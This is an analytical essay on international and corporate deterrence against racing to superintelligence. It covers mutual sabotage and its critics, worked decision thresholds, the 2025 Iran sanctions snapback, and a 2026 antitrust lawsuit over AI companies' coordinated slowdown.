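The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side's ability to retaliate deters a nuclear attack. Retaliation would not work here, according to the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), because once one side has gained total dominance, the other has no credible second strike. The sabotage must therefore come before the project succeeds, as must the response to any breach that could win outright.

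In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that dominance would follow. They point out that China was only about six months behind the United States, could probably steal American models, and could protect its nuclear forces against an AI-assisted attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a short lead could become a large one if AI systems took over AI research entirely, a stage they call an intelligence recursion.

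Rivals might not recognise that stage in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much. Senior American officials said the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had surprised them in January 2025. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and sabotage it.

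A fearful state might act on weaker evidence when the stakes are higher. Suppose that B would lose 30 if A dominated it, and 6 if it launched a sabotage attack, counting the likely consequences. If the attack is sure to work, it is worthwhile for B once the chance that A is about to win exceeds 20 percent. At that threshold, four out of five attacks would hit a rival that was not about to win. Arnold adds that each side would know the other was reasoning this way, and might strike first to avoid being attacked.

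Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. They say that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. States could also talk regularly about what they would not tolerate, and begin with limited sabotage as a warning. Their reply is strongest against the charge that threats of sabotage create the danger. It is weaker as evidence that the threats would work, because talks and warnings cannot help a state that never detects the project.

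Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who helped write the draft treaty discussed earlier, notes that developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them, though he calls this a limited sample. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think protecting a project would take a lot of time and effort. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

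In a further objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, the RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and two colleagues argue that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Under the earlier condition, a breach is not worthwhile if the chance of stopping it is at least W/(W + K), where W is the value of a lasting lead and K is what the violator loses by failing. If W is 30 and the violator loses only the 1 it spent on the project, rivals need a 97 percent chance of stopping the breach. If failure also ends an agreement worth 3 to the violator, they need only an 88 percent chance. The threat of sabotage therefore deters better when it supports a valuable agreement than when it replaces one.

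Hendrycks and Khoja accept part of this. They say the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, since a state that has to protect its project has less to spend on research. They also think that more stable versions of this deterrence would include verification, and that fear of sabotage could persuade states to allow it. Abecassis considers this last argument circular, because a state needs some knowledge of a rival's project before it can credibly threaten to attack it.

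States would also have to believe their rivals would carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to that of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments grasp what is at stake, but that may not happen in time.

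Abecassis would set the limit earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. These activities are easier to monitor and leave more time to respond, but limiting them would also delay some of AI's benefits.

Another way to gain time is to make a rival's lead less decisive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. If K is 3 and stronger defences cut W from 30 to 9, deterrence requires a 75 percent chance of stopping a breach instead of 91 percent. A state that could survive a rival's success would also have less reason to attack on a doubtful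 report.

### Sanctions that return automatically

Parties can shorten the decision delay by choosing the response before any breach occurs. The 2015 Iran deal did this with a mechanism called snapback. Normally, the UN Security Council must vote to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Under snapback, if a party to the deal reported serious violations, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not veto their return.

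France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. Only four Security Council members voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Six earlier resolutions came back into force on 27 September, according to a joint statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office. Nichols (2025) reported in *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* that the restored measures include an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on enriching uranium. The EU's trade restrictions took effect on 30 September, according to Baker McKenzie's *Sanctions on Iran reinstated following triggering of JCPOA snapback by E3*.

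The UN sanctions therefore took 30 days to return. But Iran had announced in May 2019 that it would stop observing some of the deal's limits and first exceeded them that July, more than six years before the three governments acted. They had reasons to wait, since the United States had left the deal first and they still hoped to negotiate. The mechanism removed the delay in the Security Council, but the governments could still take years to decide to use it. When they did, their right to use it was about to expire, in October 2025. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* reports that the governments said they would use the 30 days to seek an extension. When they got no agreement, they had to restore all the sanctions or lose the option.

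Automatic responses are more credible because a violator gains less by testing the other side's resolve. An article in War on the Rocks cites Schelling's version of this argument, which concerns a device that would launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. But an automatic response is just as certain to follow an error. The snapback rules, which prevented any one permanent member from blocking the return of sanctions on Iran, would also have let a member that wrongly accused Iran restore them alone by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted.

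Parties can still dispute whether anyone has validly triggered the response. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, after leaving the deal, but the UN Secretariat declined to restore the sanctions, as Iran's foreign minister recalled in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions* (2025). In 2025, Iran argued that the three European governments known as the E3 had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes, according to IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*. Russia and China joined Iran in calling the result "null and void", a claim that the E3 (2025) rejected in a letter to the UN. Sanctions hurt less if large trading partners ignore them. Iran also moved to suspend its latest agreement with the IAEA, so snapback threatened to make any further breach harder to detect.

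For AI, an automatic rule would be safer for inspections than for severe penalties. The draft treaty's consensus rule lets the United States or China delay a challenge inspection indefinitely. The treaty could instead let an inspection go ahead after a week unless the Executive Council rejects it. In the earlier example, satellite images produced about 40 false alarms a year. If each led straight to a penalty, the agreement would not last long. If inspectors checked each site first and misjudged one innocent site in 100, there would be a wrongful penalty about once every two and a half years.

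### Matching the response to the evidence

When evidence is uncertain, a cheap step taken early can achieve more than a severe one taken late. Let H be the harm that a step does if there was no breach, and G the good it does if there was. The step is worth taking once the chance of a breach reaches

H/(H + G).

If an inspection does nine times as much good after a real breach as harm after a false alarm, a 10 percent chance of a breach is enough to justify it. Ending the agreement might do nine times as much harm after a false alarm as good after a real breach, in which case the chance of a breach would have to be at least 90 percent.

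The next table applies this to an invented case. B starts by thinking there is a 2 percent chance that A has a secret project. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable each piece of evidence is if A has such a project than if A does not.

| New evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a breach | Reasonable step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales do not match A's register | 3 | 6% | Ask for an explanation |
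| A factory uses too much power | 5 | 23% | Demand an inspection |
| An engineer reports a secret project | 4 | 55% | Suspend chip supplies and prepare to resume development |
| A keeps inspectors out for a month | 10 | 92% | Collect the deposit and resume development |

None of these signals is convincing alone, but together they can be. The calculation assumes they are independent. If the engineer's report was based on the same power readings, B would count the same evidence twice and be too confident.

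This approach also fits the earlier result that partners can limit the damage from false alarms by judging several periods' results together. Inspectors could collect evidence every day and respond to weak signals immediately with questions and visits, while the parties decided on severe penalties at a quarterly review. Waiting for the review would add up to three months to the delay. At r = 1, the two developers could tolerate that if detection and the other steps took less than eight months. If faster progress had cut the longest delay they could tolerate to about three months, a quarterly review would be too slow, so the agreement would need an emergency procedure for strong evidence.

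Visible steps reveal to a violator what inspectors suspect and give it time to hide the evidence. If inspectors also visited other sites at random, a visit would reveal less about their suspicions. B should also state which breach each step responds to and what would end the step, much as American Airlines labelled its retaliatory fares. Otherwise A might mistake a suspension of chip supplies for a new breach and retaliate in turn. Once A clears up the suspicion, B can lift the measure, just as a forgiving strategy returns to cooperation.

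### When the parties are companies

Agreements between companies face a legal obstacle that agreements between states do not. US antitrust law restricts agreements in which competitors limit what they offer their customers, and a promise to develop AI more slowly might count as one.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes the first large test of this. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on 18 September 2026 in a federal court in California, and want to represent other subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown, largely on 12 September. On that day Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs argue that slower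 progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

A central question in the antitrust lawsuit against AI companies is whether executives who publicly endorse the same idea have made an agreement. Even if they have, its safety purpose may not make it lawful, since the plaintiffs' lead lawyer argues that "private self-serving agreements" between companies should not control AI safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

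Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote that the government could help by mediating talks between the companies, or at least by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. Altman's approach is quicker, but it leaves each company with the legal risk of whatever it does with its rivals. A waiver would take time to obtain, and one that covers only conversations might not protect a company that helps to punish a violator.

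The law could affect how companies respond to a defection as well as whether they cooperate at all. The lysine cartel shared detailed information and punished members who broke the agreement. A court might see the same pattern if AI companies jointly persuaded a chip supplier to cut off a rival, or fined one another for training models too fast. Resuming its own development would probably be a company's safest response legally, because it would be competing again, but this response is also the most likely to bring back the danger that the agreement was meant to reduce.

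Legal doubt also lengthens the decision delay, since lawyers would have to review each response before a company acted. The government could avoid much of this delay by making the limits law and enforcing them itself. Companies would then be following a law rather than a private agreement, and would not need to see each other's plans. An independent inspector could report possible violations to the regulator, which could set the penalties in advance. The response could then be quick, although the law might take years to pass.
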